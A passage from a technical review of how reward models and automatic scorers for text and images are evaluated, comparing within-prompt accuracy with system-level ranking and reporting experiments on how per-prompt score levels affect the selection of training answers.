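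An independent auditor tested each head by checking how often it scored the preferred answer higher. A head passed if it was right at least 65% of the time and the result was statistically reliable. Only 1 of the 19 heads passed on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of human preferences, while 17 passed on RewardBench and 18 on pairs from HelpSteer2. The verbosity head was right 39% of the time on HH-RLHF but 95% of the time on HelpSteer2 pairs chosen to differ mainly in verbosity.

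A head that fails on HH-RLHF may still measure its attribute correctly. The sample mixed pairs in which people chose the more helpful answer with pairs in which they chose the less harmful one. People may have chosen a polite refusal because it was less harmful, even though it was less helpful, and an accurate helpfulness head would then score the rejected answer higher. Likewise, a verbosity head can be accurate and still fail to predict preferences among answers where length is a fault.

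But the audit has serious weaknesses. It reports results for heads called "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness", none of which appears in Wang and colleagues' list of the 19 attributes. At least some of the labels were therefore wrong, which makes the results for individual heads unreliable, though the number of heads that passed doesn't depend on their names. HelpSteer2 was also not an entirely new test, because Wang and colleagues had trained five of the heads on HelpSteer, an earlier dataset with ratings of the same five attributes. The audit is still a useful warning that the same scores can look worthless or excellent depending on the choice of pairs.

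### Ranking answers and ranking systems

Machine translation researchers have long tested their scorers, which they call metrics, in two ways, a practice Gehrmann traces to yearly comparisons that began in 2007. Segment-level agreement is how well a metric orders individual translations, and system-level agreement is how well it orders whole translation systems, usually by their average scores. A metric that does well on one doesn't always do well on the other.

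A metric that often misjudges individual segments can still rank systems correctly. Suppose system A gives the better translation of 60% of sentences, and a metric picks the better translation 60% of the time, with random errors. The metric will then prefer A on 52% of sentences (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). On 100 sentences that lead could easily be luck, but on 5,000 the metric will almost certainly rank A first.

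The opposite can happen when the errors all favour the same system. Suppose A is better on 52% of sentences and the metric ranks the two systems correctly on 95% of sentences, but every error favours B, perhaps because B's style resembles the metric's training data. The metric will then score A higher on only 47% of sentences and rank the worse system first. The closer two systems are in quality, the smaller the bias needed to reverse their order.

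Landesberg argues that overall correlation is often an adequate check for a judge that compares systems, though not for one that picks answers. But if all the systems answer the same prompts, the prompt levels cancel when one compares the systems' averages, as they do in best-of-n. A high overall correlation that comes from prompt levels is then no evidence that the judge will order the systems correctly. It's better to compare the judge's order of systems with an order based on trusted labels.

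Gehrmann recommends that tests of reward models report segment-level agreement and calibration, and regards RewardBench 2's accuracy as closer to a system-level measure. This is debatable, because choosing the best of four answers to one prompt is a decision about individual outputs. Either way, RewardBench 2 doesn't report calibration. Translation researchers have also had to add rules for ties, because modern systems are often so close that a metric should be able to score two translations as equal. RewardBench 2's Ties questions address a similar problem for reward models.

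### Whether one tool can do both jobs

Gehrmann thinks people who build reward models and people who build metrics are solving the same problem and should share methods. They seldom do. In a sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other.

To show the consequences, Gehrmann tried CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, on a test designed for reward models, in which the scorer must pick the better of two similar translations. It was right 86% of the time from English into Chinese, ahead of GPT-4o at 80%, but only 59% of the time from Chinese into English, where GPT-4o reached 77%. In another experiment, language models judged whether summaries were supported by the original article. Their correlation with human judgements was at most 0.50, while a metric trained for the task reached 0.59. The results are mixed and might differ with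 newer models, but they suggest that reward-model developers should at least include existing metrics as baselines.

A developer could build a reward model and an evaluation metric in the same way but keep the metric out of training. Gehrmann rejects using one score for both training and evaluation because of Goodhart's law.

*On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) makes a stronger objection, which applies even if nobody trains on the score. Some metrics compare a translation with a reference translation, usually written by a person. A reference-free metric uses only the original text and the translation being scored. It assigns a score to every possible translation, so a system that always produced the highest-scoring one would be perfect by the metric's definition. The metric is therefore itself a kind of translation system, and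 using it to measure progress rewards other systems for producing translations similar to its own.

In one example, a German sentence says that a man isn't ill but has quite a hangover. The German word for hangover, *Kater*, also means tomcat. Prism-src, a metric that scores text by the probability a translation model assigns to it, gave the human translation −1.6. It gave a better score, −0.4, to a version in which the man has "only one powerful cat".

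Deutsch and colleagues then searched for outputs that three reference-free metrics would score highly. For COMET-QE, another translation metric, they generated several German-to-English translations of each sentence and kept the highest-scoring one (best-of-n). These translations scored 38% higher than those of the best system in an international competition. Yet metrics that use references often rated the outputs from these searches as average or worse. Prism-src also scored the human German-to-English translations below those of every competing system except one.

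Deutsch and colleagues couldn't afford new human ratings, so they measured quality with metrics that compare outputs with human references. These metrics give higher scores to text that resembles the references, which makes them a less independent check. Agrawal and colleagues had earlier found no evidence that Prism-src's bias toward translations like its own distorted its ranking of systems. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias still exists. The bias seemed weaker in COMET-QE, which was trained on human judgements.

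A reward model is reference-free in the same sense, since its only inputs are the prompt and the output. Like COMET-QE, a reward model trained on human preferences may be less biased towards text that resembles its own. But for every prompt there is still an answer it scores highest, and if a policy finds a better one, the score will go down. This matters more for measuring progress than for early training, when most of the policy's answers are much worse than the one the reward model scores highest.

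Deutsch and colleagues would rather pay for human references than rely on reference-free scores. References also help model judges, according to Gehrmann, and reference-free metrics still trail those that use references, though they have improved a lot since 2022. But a reference is less useful for an open-ended request, where a good answer may look nothing like it. Deutsch and colleagues concede that judging some qualities, such as fluency, does not obviously require a reference, and they offer no unbiased automatic alternative. In such cases they would use reference-free scores as diagnostics, for example to flag translations that may contain a serious error so that a person can check them.

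## Audits of image scorers

Developers score the output of text-to-image generators much as they score chatbot answers. They use the scores to pick the best of several pictures and to train generators, and they publish average scores to show that a new generator beats an old one. Many studies use the same few scorers, so one can compare how well these scorers choose between pictures with how well they grade them.

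### What the scorers learned from

CLIP is a network that turns pictures and texts into embeddings, and its training gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Hartwig, Engel and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Quality Metrics for Text-to-Image Generation*, define CLIPScore as

CLIPScore = w · max(cos(text embedding, picture embedding), 0)

where w is a constant that rescales the result. The cosine is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. CLIP learned from captions, not from people's preferences, so CLIPScore is not a preference-trained reward model. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes it as only an indirect proxy for preference, because it can miss failures of realism and visual quality.

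Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, trained CLIP further on 25,205 choices made by users of a public chat channel. Users sent prompts to a bot, which usually returned four pictures, and the users then picked one to refine. The training aimed to raise the similarity between the prompt and the chosen picture and lower it for the others. On 5,000 choices, the resulting scorer, the first Human Preference Score (HPS), identified the user's pick 43.5% of the time, compared with about 33% for CLIP and 26% for random guessing. Humans were right only 42% of the time, so differences in taste probably limit how accurate any scorer can be on this data.

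Four later scorers are now common. The details below come from *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) and, for HPSv2, from *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026).

| Scorer | Built on | Learned from |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP, another network for pictures and text | About 137,000 rankings by trained annotators |
| PickScore | CLIP | About 500,000 choices by visitors to a public website |
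| HPSv2 | CLIP | A large collection of human choices between two pictures |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that can also read pictures | About a million human choices between two pictures |

*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) points out that many image reward models learn from comparisons, but developers then use them to score single images. The proof about prompt levels therefore also applies to these models.

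### Choosing the better of two pictures

In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a scorer from the network of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and trained it on the same mixture of data as HPSv3. They compared its within-prompt accuracy with that of other scorers on four sets of human choices, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each set comes from the project that produced the scorer of the same or a similar name.

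| Scorer | HPDv3 (from HPSv3) | HPDv2 (from HPSv2) | PickScore's data | ImageReward's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-Reward | 77.6% | 85.6% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 85.4% | 65.1% | 66.8% |
| HPSv2 | 65.3% | 83.3% | 63.8% | 65.7% |
| PickScore | 65.6% | 79.8% | 70.5% | 61.6% |
| ImageReward | 58.6% | 74.0% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| Aesthetic Score Predictor | 59.9% | 76.8% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
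| CLIP | 48.6% | 65.1% | 60.8% | 57.1% |

The choice of test set matters more than most differences between scorers. DiT-Reward is right 85.6% of the time on HPDv2 and 67.0% on ImageReward's data. HPSv2 drops from 83.3% on its own test set to 65.3% on HPDv3, which contains pictures from more recent generators. PickScore leads only on data from its own website.

The Aesthetic Score Predictor does not take the prompt as input, yet it beats ImageReward on HPDv2. Many of the choices in that set are therefore predictable from the images alone. A scorer trained on such data could learn to ignore the prompt and still reach a high within-prompt accuracy.

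### Three tasks for one score

Accuracy on pairs covers only one use of a score. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, separated three tasks: scoring single pictures, choosing between two pictures for one prompt, and putting whole generators in order by their average scores. They produced pictures for about 2,000 prompts with four generators (Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Muse and Imagen) and collected about 108,000 human judgements of how well the pictures matched their prompts. Raters used four templates:

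- On the Likert template, they rated a picture's consistency with the prompt from 1 to 5.
- On the word-level template, they marked each word of the prompt as matched, not matched or unsure.
- On the question template, they answered yes-or-no questions that a language model had written from the prompt.
- On the side-by-side template, they chose between two generators' pictures or said they were unsure.

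Each template has its own faults. Three raters gave consistency ratings of 2, 3 and 4 to a picture of a raccoon and a cat with the prompt "The raccoon holds the cat". For "A church without a steeple", the questions included both "Does the church have a steeple?" and "Is the steeple missing?", so no picture could get a yes to both. Agreement among raters (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) was below 0.5 in 6 of 12 side-by-side comparisons between generators, but above 0.5 on the other templates with one exception. The low agreement may come from pairs in which both pictures matched the prompt about equally well.

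The scorers included DSG, which works like the question template but has a second model answer the questions from the picture. Its score is the share answered correctly. VQAScore uses the probability that a model answers yes when asked whether the picture matches the prompt. Wiles and colleagues also built their own question-based scorer, Gecko. These results are for the half of the prompts that they wrote to cover particular skills, such as counting and colour.

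| Scorer | Correlation with Likert ratings | Correct side-by-side choices |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.18 | 67.2% |
| DSG | 0.45 | 58.1% |
| VQAScore | 0.57 | 76.5% |
| Gecko with Gemini Flash | 0.59 | 78.8% |

CLIP beats DSG at choosing between two pictures, but DSG's scores correlate far better with the ratings. Wiles and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each generator, with one picture per prompt. The correlation therefore depends on comparisons between pictures for different prompts, which grading requires, while side-by-side choices are between pictures for the same prompt.

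DSG's scoring method may explain both of its results. It scores a picture by the share of the prompt's requirements that the picture meets, which has a similar meaning for every prompt and so helps with grading. But if a prompt yields four questions, only five scores are possible, so many pictures tie. For the prompt "The number 0 made of smaller circles", DSG gave 0 to the pictures from both SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5, although people's ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.2 and 0.67 respectively. In Landesberg's audit, GPT-5's scores for chatbot answers also had many ties.

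VQAScore and Gecko do well on both tasks, so a scorer doesn't have to give up one for the other.

CLIP did worst at ordering the generators. On the prompts where raters agreed most, people found a clear difference in five of the six pairs of generators. CLIP reversed two of those five, placing Stable Diffusion 1.5 above Imagen and SDXL above Muse. The other scorers reversed none. Prompt shifts can't explain the reversals, because every generator used the same prompts. Both errors favour a Stable Diffusion model, so CLIP may score those models' images higher than their match to the prompt deserves.

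### Correct choices and a wrong average

Wiles and colleagues explain how the tasks can come apart with an invented example. Generator A does much better than generator B on one prompt, where B's picture is terrible, and slightly worse on two others, where both pictures are reasonable. Most people would call A the better generator. Suppose a scorer gives these scores:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
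|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better picture, according to people | A, by a lot | B, slightly | B, slightly | |
| Score for A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score for B | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.55 |

The scorer chooses correctly on all three prompts, but it gives B a much higher average score. Wiles and colleagues describe such a scorer as badly calibrated across prompts, because it could give 0.7 to a poor picture on one prompt and 0.5 to a good picture on another.

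The averages rank the generators wrongly because equal score gaps don't represent equal differences in quality. A's large advantage on prompt 1 counts for only 0.05 points, while each of B's slight advantages counts for 0.7. The gap on prompt 1 would have to be more than 28 times as large to put A ahead. Prompt shifts can't be the cause here either, since they cancel when both generators get the same prompts. Counting wins would also put B ahead, because B wins two of the three prompts.

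In the reverse case, A scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.72, and B scores 0.1, 0.69 and 0.71. The averages, 0.74 and 0.5, now rank the generators correctly, but the scorer picks the wrong picture on prompts 2 and 3. Those errors hardly affect the averages because the two scores differ by only 0.01 on each prompt.

Developers use both average scores and win rates. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* compares training methods by their mean PickScore and HPSv3 over a set of test prompts. For ImageReward, it instead gives the share of prompts on which each method scores highest, so that a few favourable prompts can't produce the whole improvement.

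### Preference-trained scorers on the same test

CLIP learned from captions, so its failures don't show that a scorer trained on comparisons would fail the same way. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested preference-trained scorers on both pairs and systems. For each of 2,000 prompts, experts saw pictures from two of 16 generators, chosen at random, and picked the better-looking one. They separately judged which picture matched the prompt better, and could declare a tie.

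Pair-level agreement is 0.5 for a scorer that guesses and 1 for one that always agrees with the experts. To measure agreement at the system level, Liang and colleagues averaged each generator's scores and compared the resulting order with the experts' order. They also calculated how many places, on average, a generator was from its correct rank.

| Scorer | What the experts judged | Agreement on pairs | Rank correlation for systems | Average error in places |
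|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Looks | 0.51 | 0.05 | 5.25 |
| HPSv2 | Looks | 0.54 | 0.24 | 4.88 |
| HPSv3 | Looks | 0.60 | 0.24 | 4.75 |
| Anchor-based match | Looks | 0.63 | 0.83 | 2.06 |
| VQAScore | Match to prompt | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1.88 |
| Step-by-step deduction | Match to prompt | 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.25 |

A random ordering of 16 generators puts each one about 5.3 places from its correct rank on average. ImageReward's ranking is no better, and HPSv3's is only slightly better.

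Liang and colleagues developed both the anchor-based match and the step-by-step deduction. Experts picked 180 pictures as anchors, three for each of six quality levels in each of ten subject areas. A general model that reads pictures compares the new picture with an anchor from the middle of the scale, then moves up or down. If the new picture's structure is worse than an anchor's, for example because of a deformed hand, it can't receive that anchor's level or a higher one. For the deduction method, the researchers trained a model on expert reviews to list a picture's faults, subtract points for each and give a score from 1 to 10.

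HPSv3 is almost as good as the anchor-based match at choosing between two pictures, but far worse at ordering the generators. Random errors would largely average out over many pictures, so HPSv3 probably makes errors that favour some generators over others. Liang and colleagues show that ImageReward can give a high score to a vivid picture with severe deformities. A generator that often produces vivid colours would gain from such an error on many prompts. Unequal units could also distort the averages, as in the invented example. If the averages cover only the pictures the experts saw, each generator would have about 250 pictures, mostly for different prompts from the others', so prompt levels would add noise.

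The comparison isn't entirely fair to the older scorers. They were trained on people's overall preferences, which include how well a picture matches the prompt, while the experts here judged only how it looked. With 16 generators, a correlation of 0.24 also can't be distinguished from zero, though 0.83 clearly can. Even so, a developer who had seen only HPSv3's agreement on pairs would not have expected it to rank the generators so poorly.

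### Whether the scorers see what is in the picture

A scorer that relies on vivid colours measures the wrong thing. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem by having the scorer rate the same picture twice, once with a correct caption and once with a wrong one. The correct caption should score higher, and the picture's looks can't influence the result because the picture doesn't change. They used eight sets of such questions, including Winoground, where the wrong caption rearranges the same things, WhatsUp, where it changes their positions, and CV-Count, where it changes their number.

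| Scorer | Human choices (ImageReward's data) | Average of the eight visual tests | Winoground | WhatsUp | CV-Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1% | 68.2% | 55.4% | 48.9% | 57.8% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 68.5% | 56.8% | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 63.8% | 54.6% | 50.6% | 52.8% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 66.3% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 76.5% | 66.9% | 85.9% | 62.7% |
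| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6% | 89.4% | 83.4% | 97.0% | 70.5% |

The four older scorers score close to chance on all three of the tests shown separately. HPSv3 does better, but it scores well below Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model its developers started from. Training on preferences raised the model's accuracy at predicting human choices by 10 points but lowered its average on the visual tests by 13. Su and colleagues attribute this to the training pairs, in which the two pictures often differ in style, flaws and content all at once, so a model can predict most choices from appearance alone.

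But this test also depends on prompt levels, because it compares scores for two different captions. Suppose a scorer gives a picture of two cats a score of 4 with the caption "two cats" and 3 with "three cats". Adding 2 to every score for "three cats" would leave the order of all pictures for that caption unchanged, but the scorer would now choose the wrong caption. Training on same-prompt pairs doesn't prevent this shift. Some of the failures, and some of HPSv3's decline, could therefore come from unequal levels instead of poor vision. Testing with two pictures and two captions could separate these causes, since the scorer would only have to score the right picture higher for each caption.

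A second experiment suggests that poor vision is at least part of the problem. Su and colleagues trained a small model on about 120,000 ordinary pairs from ImageReward's data and about 37,000 pairs that share a picture but have different captions. It predicted human choices about as well as HPSv3 (66.3%) and did much better on the visual tests. They then used it for best-of-n on GenEval, a set of prompts that call for particular objects, colours, positions and numbers. Choosing from 50 SD-Turbo pictures per prompt, it was correct 64.5% of the time, compared with 62.4% for the next-best scorer. Prompt levels don't affect best-of-n, so the new model must have been better at ordering pictures for the same prompt. Unlike ordinary preference pairs, the shared-picture pairs also connect different prompts.

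### How far the scorers agree

If several scorers all measured quality well, they would usually agree. Kim and Mills (2026), in *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, compared four scorers on 100 prompts. The generators they used build each picture from random noise, and some noise samples give better results than others. They trained small networks to predict, before SDXL generated anything, which of 100 noise samples would lead to the highest HPSv2 score. They then checked whether each scorer rated the resulting picture above an ordinary one.

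With the most successful of three such networks, the HPSv3 score improved on 61 prompts, HPSv2 on 58, PickScore on 56 and ImageReward on 43. All four scores improved together on only 16 prompts, and on 12 and 14 with the other two networks. Ignoring ties, these counts imply that any two of HPSv2, HPSv3 and PickScore agreed on 67 or 68 prompts. ImageReward agreed with each of the others on 54 to 59, compared with about 50 expected by chance.

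Kim and Mills conclude that HPSv2 and PickScore are better targets than ImageReward for this kind of selection, because improvements on them carry over to other scorers more often. However, agreement between scorers is weak evidence of accuracy here, since HPSv2 and PickScore both build on CLIP and HPSv3's training mixture includes data from both projects. Agreement among the three may therefore reflect shared errors as well as accuracy. The pictures in each pair were also probably similar in quality, which makes disagreement more likely.

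The same experiments show how much a scorer's average depends on the prompts. Without any selection of noise, four generators received these average HPSv3 scores on two sets of prompts:

| Generator | Prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark | Prompts from PickScore's data |
|---|---|---|
| DreamShaper | 13.9 | 9.3 |
| PixArt-Σ | 12.4 | 8.1 |
| Hunyuan-DiT | 11.9 | 7.3 |
| SDXL | 10.6 | 6.7 |

The generators rank in the same order on both sets. But the worst generator on the first set scores higher than the best one on the second, so comparing generators tested on different sets could put any of them ahead.

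In *Naïve PAINE*, Kim, Thai and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for single prompts. They generated 20 pictures for each of 50 prompts with several generators, and the average PickScore depended more on the prompt than on the generator. The spread of the scores also varied by prompt. Some prompts may be harder to draw, in which case their lower scores would be correct grades. But a scorer that gave some prompts lower scores for no good reason would produce the same pattern.

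## Controlled experiments on score levels across prompts

If a scorer gives low scores to every output for one prompt, the outputs may be bad, or the scorer may just have an arbitrary low level for that prompt. It is hard to tell these apart by auditing a finished scorer. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore deliberately changed the prompt levels, during training and afterwards, and measured how this affected which answers a developer would select.

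### Measuring pooled selection

Their test, Poolwise, starts with a collection of answers to many prompts. Each answer has a score from the reward model and an independent quality label, such as a human rating. The test keeps the K answers with the highest scores and averages their labels:

U = (1/K) Σ u_i

where u_i is the label of a kept answer. In the main analysis, K is 30% of the collection. Poolwise reports within-prompt accuracy separately, so one can see whether a better selection also comes with better ranking.

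Most of the experiments use HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated the helpfulness of chatbot answers from 0 to 4. One person rated each answer, and the experiments use prompts with four rated answers. On the 1,123 prompts in the main test, selecting answers at random gives an average rating of 2.85. Selecting the highest-rated answers gives 3.81, the maximum possible average.

### Correct, shuffled and missing averages

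Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models to predict ratings, starting from two small Qwen3 language models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. The usual loss for this task is the squared error, which splits into two parts. Suppose a prompt has n answers with scores r_j and ratings h_j. If e_j = r_j − h_j is the error on each answer and a bar marks an average, then

(1/n) Σ e_j² = (1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

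The term (1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt, while (r̄ − h̄)² depends only on the average scores for that prompt. If people rated two answers 3 and 1 and the model gives them 4 and 2, the first term is 0 because the gap between the answers is right, and the second is 1 because both scores are 1 point too high.

At each size, the researchers trained three versions that differed only in how they treated the level. The correct version used the full loss. The shuffled version replaced each prompt's average rating with the average from another prompt, so its targets were in the right range but matched to the wrong prompts. The omitted version dropped the level term, so the loss did not constrain the levels. All three learned from the same 5,239 prompts, and the researchers repeated the training with five random seeds.

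| Parameters | Average ratings in training | Within-prompt accuracy | Average rating of selected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| 1.7 billion | Shuffled | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| 1.7 billion | Omitted | 76.1% | 3.226 |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 73.4% | 3.297 |
| 0.6 billion | Shuffled | 73.7% | 3.175 |
| 0.6 billion | Omitted | 74.2% | 3.202 |

The omitted version ranks answers best at both sizes, but the correct version selects better answers. At 1.7 billion parameters, the answers it selects are rated 0.118 points higher than those of the omitted version (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160) and 0.111 points higher than those of the shuffled version (0.062 to 0.157). At 0.6 billion, the differences are 0.095 (0.050 to 0.139) and 0.122 (0.067 to 0.180), respectively. The correct version's selected answers are rated highest with every seed.

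The possible range is small, so a tenth of a point is a meaningful difference. At 1.7 billion parameters, the omitted version covers 39% of the distance from a random selection to the best possible one, and the correct version covers 52%. A developer who chose between them by within-prompt accuracy would pick the omitted version, which is worse for this job.

The averages helped only when they were matched to the right prompts. The shuffled version therefore rules out the possibility that any target for the level would help, perhaps by keeping the scores in a stable range.

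The researchers also trained models on 6,667 pairs of answers from HelpSteer2 and tested them on HelpSteer. At 1.7 billion parameters, the correct version again selected the best answers, beating the shuffled version by 0.078 points and the omitted one by 0.060. This time it also had the highest within-prompt accuracy (68.1%, against 66.4% and 65.0%), so better ranking may explain part of its lead. But when the models only had to pick the best of four answers to each prompt, the lead over the shuffled version fell to 0.021 points, which could be due to chance.

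A Bradley–Terry model trained on the same pairs selected answers rated 0.180 points lower than those the correct version selected (0.124 to 0.244). It also selected worse answers than the omitted version, although its within-prompt accuracy was higher, at 66.8%. Neither model's loss constrains the prompt level, so their different results suggest that other details of training can make the levels more or less useful.

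### Removing the levels from finished models

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested released reward models, which they could not retrain. Two small language models wrote twelve reference answers to each prompt, and the researchers subtracted the average score of these answers from the score of every candidate answer to that prompt. This procedure, called reference centring, is a prompt shift, so it can change a pooled selection but not the order of the answers to any prompt.

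Centring should improve the selection if prompt levels are arbitrary, because it would remove noise, and should make it worse if the levels reflect real differences in quality. On 378 HelpSteer prompts, centring made the selection worse for all six reward models in the main comparison.

| Reward model | Learned from | Share of selected answers replaced | Change in average rating (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
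| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | Comparisons | 50% | −0.333 (−0.430 to −0.229) |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 | Comparisons | 50% | −0.264 (−0.379 to −0.174) |
| Tulu-3 | Comparisons | 38% | −0.148 (−0.253 to −0.079) |
| URM | Ratings | 31% | −0.150 (−0.225 to −0.073) |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 28% | −0.128 (−0.216 to −0.068) |
| DPA-Mistral | Ratings | 23% | −0.066 (−0.134 to −0.018) |

For Skywork-V2-Qwen3, centring replaced half of the selected answers. The answers it removed had an average rating of 3.31 and those it added averaged 2.65, which accounts for the loss of 0.50 × (3.31 − 2.65) = 0.33 points. The model's selection beat a random one by about 0.45 points before centring and by only 0.11 afterwards.

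Two closed models used as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, gave similar results. Each rated every answer ten times, and the researchers averaged the ten ratings. Centring these averages lowered selection quality by 0.098 points for Sonnet (0.069 to 0.222) and 0.215 for Haiku (0.131 to 0.308).

The results for the comparison-trained models are the most surprising. Their training loss cannot determine the prompt level, yet removing the level lowered their performance by 0.15 to 0.33 points. They must have learned useful levels indirectly, like the scorer in the earlier example that learned to subtract points for errors. Prior exposure to the data probably doesn't explain the result for Tulu-3, since its documented training data included neither HelpSteer nor HelpSteer2.

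Noise in the reference averages can't explain the losses either. The researchers tried a version of centring that allows for noise by moving each prompt's average towards the overall average. The estimated noise was so small that the averages moved only 2% to 4% of the way there, and the selections still lost 0.04 to 0.31 points.

The levels seem to reflect more than a habit of human raters, because centring also worsened results on IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check. It lowered the share of selected answers that passed the check by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the reward model. The effect was weaker on summaries of news articles, which were measured by how much key content they covered. Coverage fell clearly for four of the six models and did not fall at all for ArmoRM.

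Score levels can be useful and still far from ideal. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated how much the six selections would improve if someone who knew the human ratings chose how many answers to take from each prompt, but had to take them in the reward model's order. The gain was 0.36 to 0.48 points, and correcting the order as well added only another 0.04 to 0.06. These figures exaggerate the difference, because the person choosing can avoid a badly ordered prompt by taking nothing from it. They also treat each rating as correct, although it comes from one person. Even so, they suggest that pooled selection has more to gain from better levels than from better ranking.

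Score levels are hard to improve. The researchers used half of the prompts to fit several formulas that combined an answer's score with the reference average. None clearly beat the raw score on the other half. WildReward-8B, which was trained specifically to give comparable scores across prompts, selected answers with an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six ordinary reward models (3.20 to 3.33).

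### When centring helps

Xu and colleagues found a case in which centring is useful. Their reward models learn the tastes of individual users from a small number of comparisons. The system then uses a threshold to label single answers as good or bad for a user and trains on those labels too. To make one threshold work for many prompts, they add a penalty during training:

((r⁺ + r⁻) / 2)²

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer in a pair. The penalty pulls their average towards zero. Training on the extra labels without the penalty lowered within-prompt accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points for users in the training data, whereas the same kind of training with the penalty raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points. The penalty made almost no difference when there were no extra labels.

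These results don't contradict Poolwise, because the two studies use scores for different purposes. Xu and colleagues want to predict whether a user would prefer one answer to another for the same prompt. Every pair has a winner and a loser, however good the two answers are, so the prompt's general score level only interferes with the prediction. Poolwise is about which answers are good compared with answers to other prompts. For example, if all the answers to an easy question are excellent, a developer may want to keep them all, but centring makes them look average.

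Others have removed offsets for training rather than for selecting answers across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski describe a 2025 method by Chaojie Wang and co-authors for removing prompt-template bias. The method learns an offset for the prompt template during RLHF and subtracts it before optimising the policy.

### How the levels differ from human ratings

Reward models' scores vary between prompts much more than human ratings do. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts account for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores, but about 0% of the variance in human ratings (95% interval −11% to 10%; the estimate can fall below zero by chance). On HelpSteer, the figures are 45% to 65% for 18 released scorers and 26% for people. The gap on HelpSteer is less certain because rater errors lower the human figure. Correcting for them raises it to between 32% and 55%, depending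 on how reliable one assumes the raters to be.

The human ratings in HelpSteer2 may also understate real differences between prompts. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that raters saw and rated two answers to a prompt together. If a good answer makes the one beside it look worse, raters will push the two ratings apart, and pairs in which both answers are good or both are bad will be harder to recognise. The slightly negative correlation between the two ratings (−0.08) fits this explanation. In HelpSteer, where people rated answers independently, ratings do differ between prompts. But the two datasets also have different raters and different sources of answers, so the cause is uncertain.

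Some reward models' score levels look wrong. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split 356 HelpSteer2 prompts into a shorter half and a longer half. All 17 released scorers they tested gave lower average scores to answers to the longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, although human ratings hardly differed between the halves. A single pass mark would therefore reject more answers to long prompts without good reason.

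In another test, the researchers replaced every prompt with the same short instruction and scored the answers again. The scores still clustered by original prompt, presumably because answers to one question share a topic and a style. But on HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating fell from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. The part of the average score that tracks human ratings therefore seems to reflect how well the answers fit the prompt. Much of the remaining variation reflects features of the text that matter little to raters.

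These score levels are useful but imperfect for setting pass marks. As described earlier, the cutoffs that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. The answers that passed had average ratings of 3.2 to 3.4, about the same as in HelpSteer, so the higher pass rate did not come mainly from poor answers. But the share of kept answers rated below 2 rose from at most 3.1% in the half used to set the cutoffs to between 3.4% and 8.5% in HelpSteer2. Because different people rated the two datasets, a rating of 3 may not mean quite the same thing in both.

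### Whether better selection produces a better policy

Selecting better answers is only worthwhile if it improves the policy trained on them. In a pilot experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a training pool by raw scores and again by centred scores. Of the answers that appeared in either training set, only 30% appeared in both. They then used DPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on each set. Judges found no difference between the two policies, with one winning 51% of the comparisons (interval 49% to 54%).

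The experiment could hardly have detected a benefit from selection, so it does not show that selection is unimportant. Each policy won only 50% to 51% of its comparisons with the original model, so neither round of training had a measurable effect. The judges were also very inconsistent. One judge kept its verdict on only 22% to 27% of prompts when the order of the two answers was swapped, and the other on only 8% to 12%.

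The training experiments were also limited to models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and two related datasets. Larger models might learn better score levels without help. The shuffled and omitted versions reused training settings chosen for the correct version, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

The choice of test may matter less when a developer is picking a released model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose among nine scorers using half of the HelpSteer prompts and tested the choice on the other half. Choosing by the quality of the selected answers instead of by within-prompt accuracy gained 0.040 points on average. The gain disappeared when they left out the 57 prompts whose four answers all had the same rating. These prompts can't contribute to within-prompt accuracy, but they affect pooled selection because one prompt may have four excellent answers and another four bad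 ones.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

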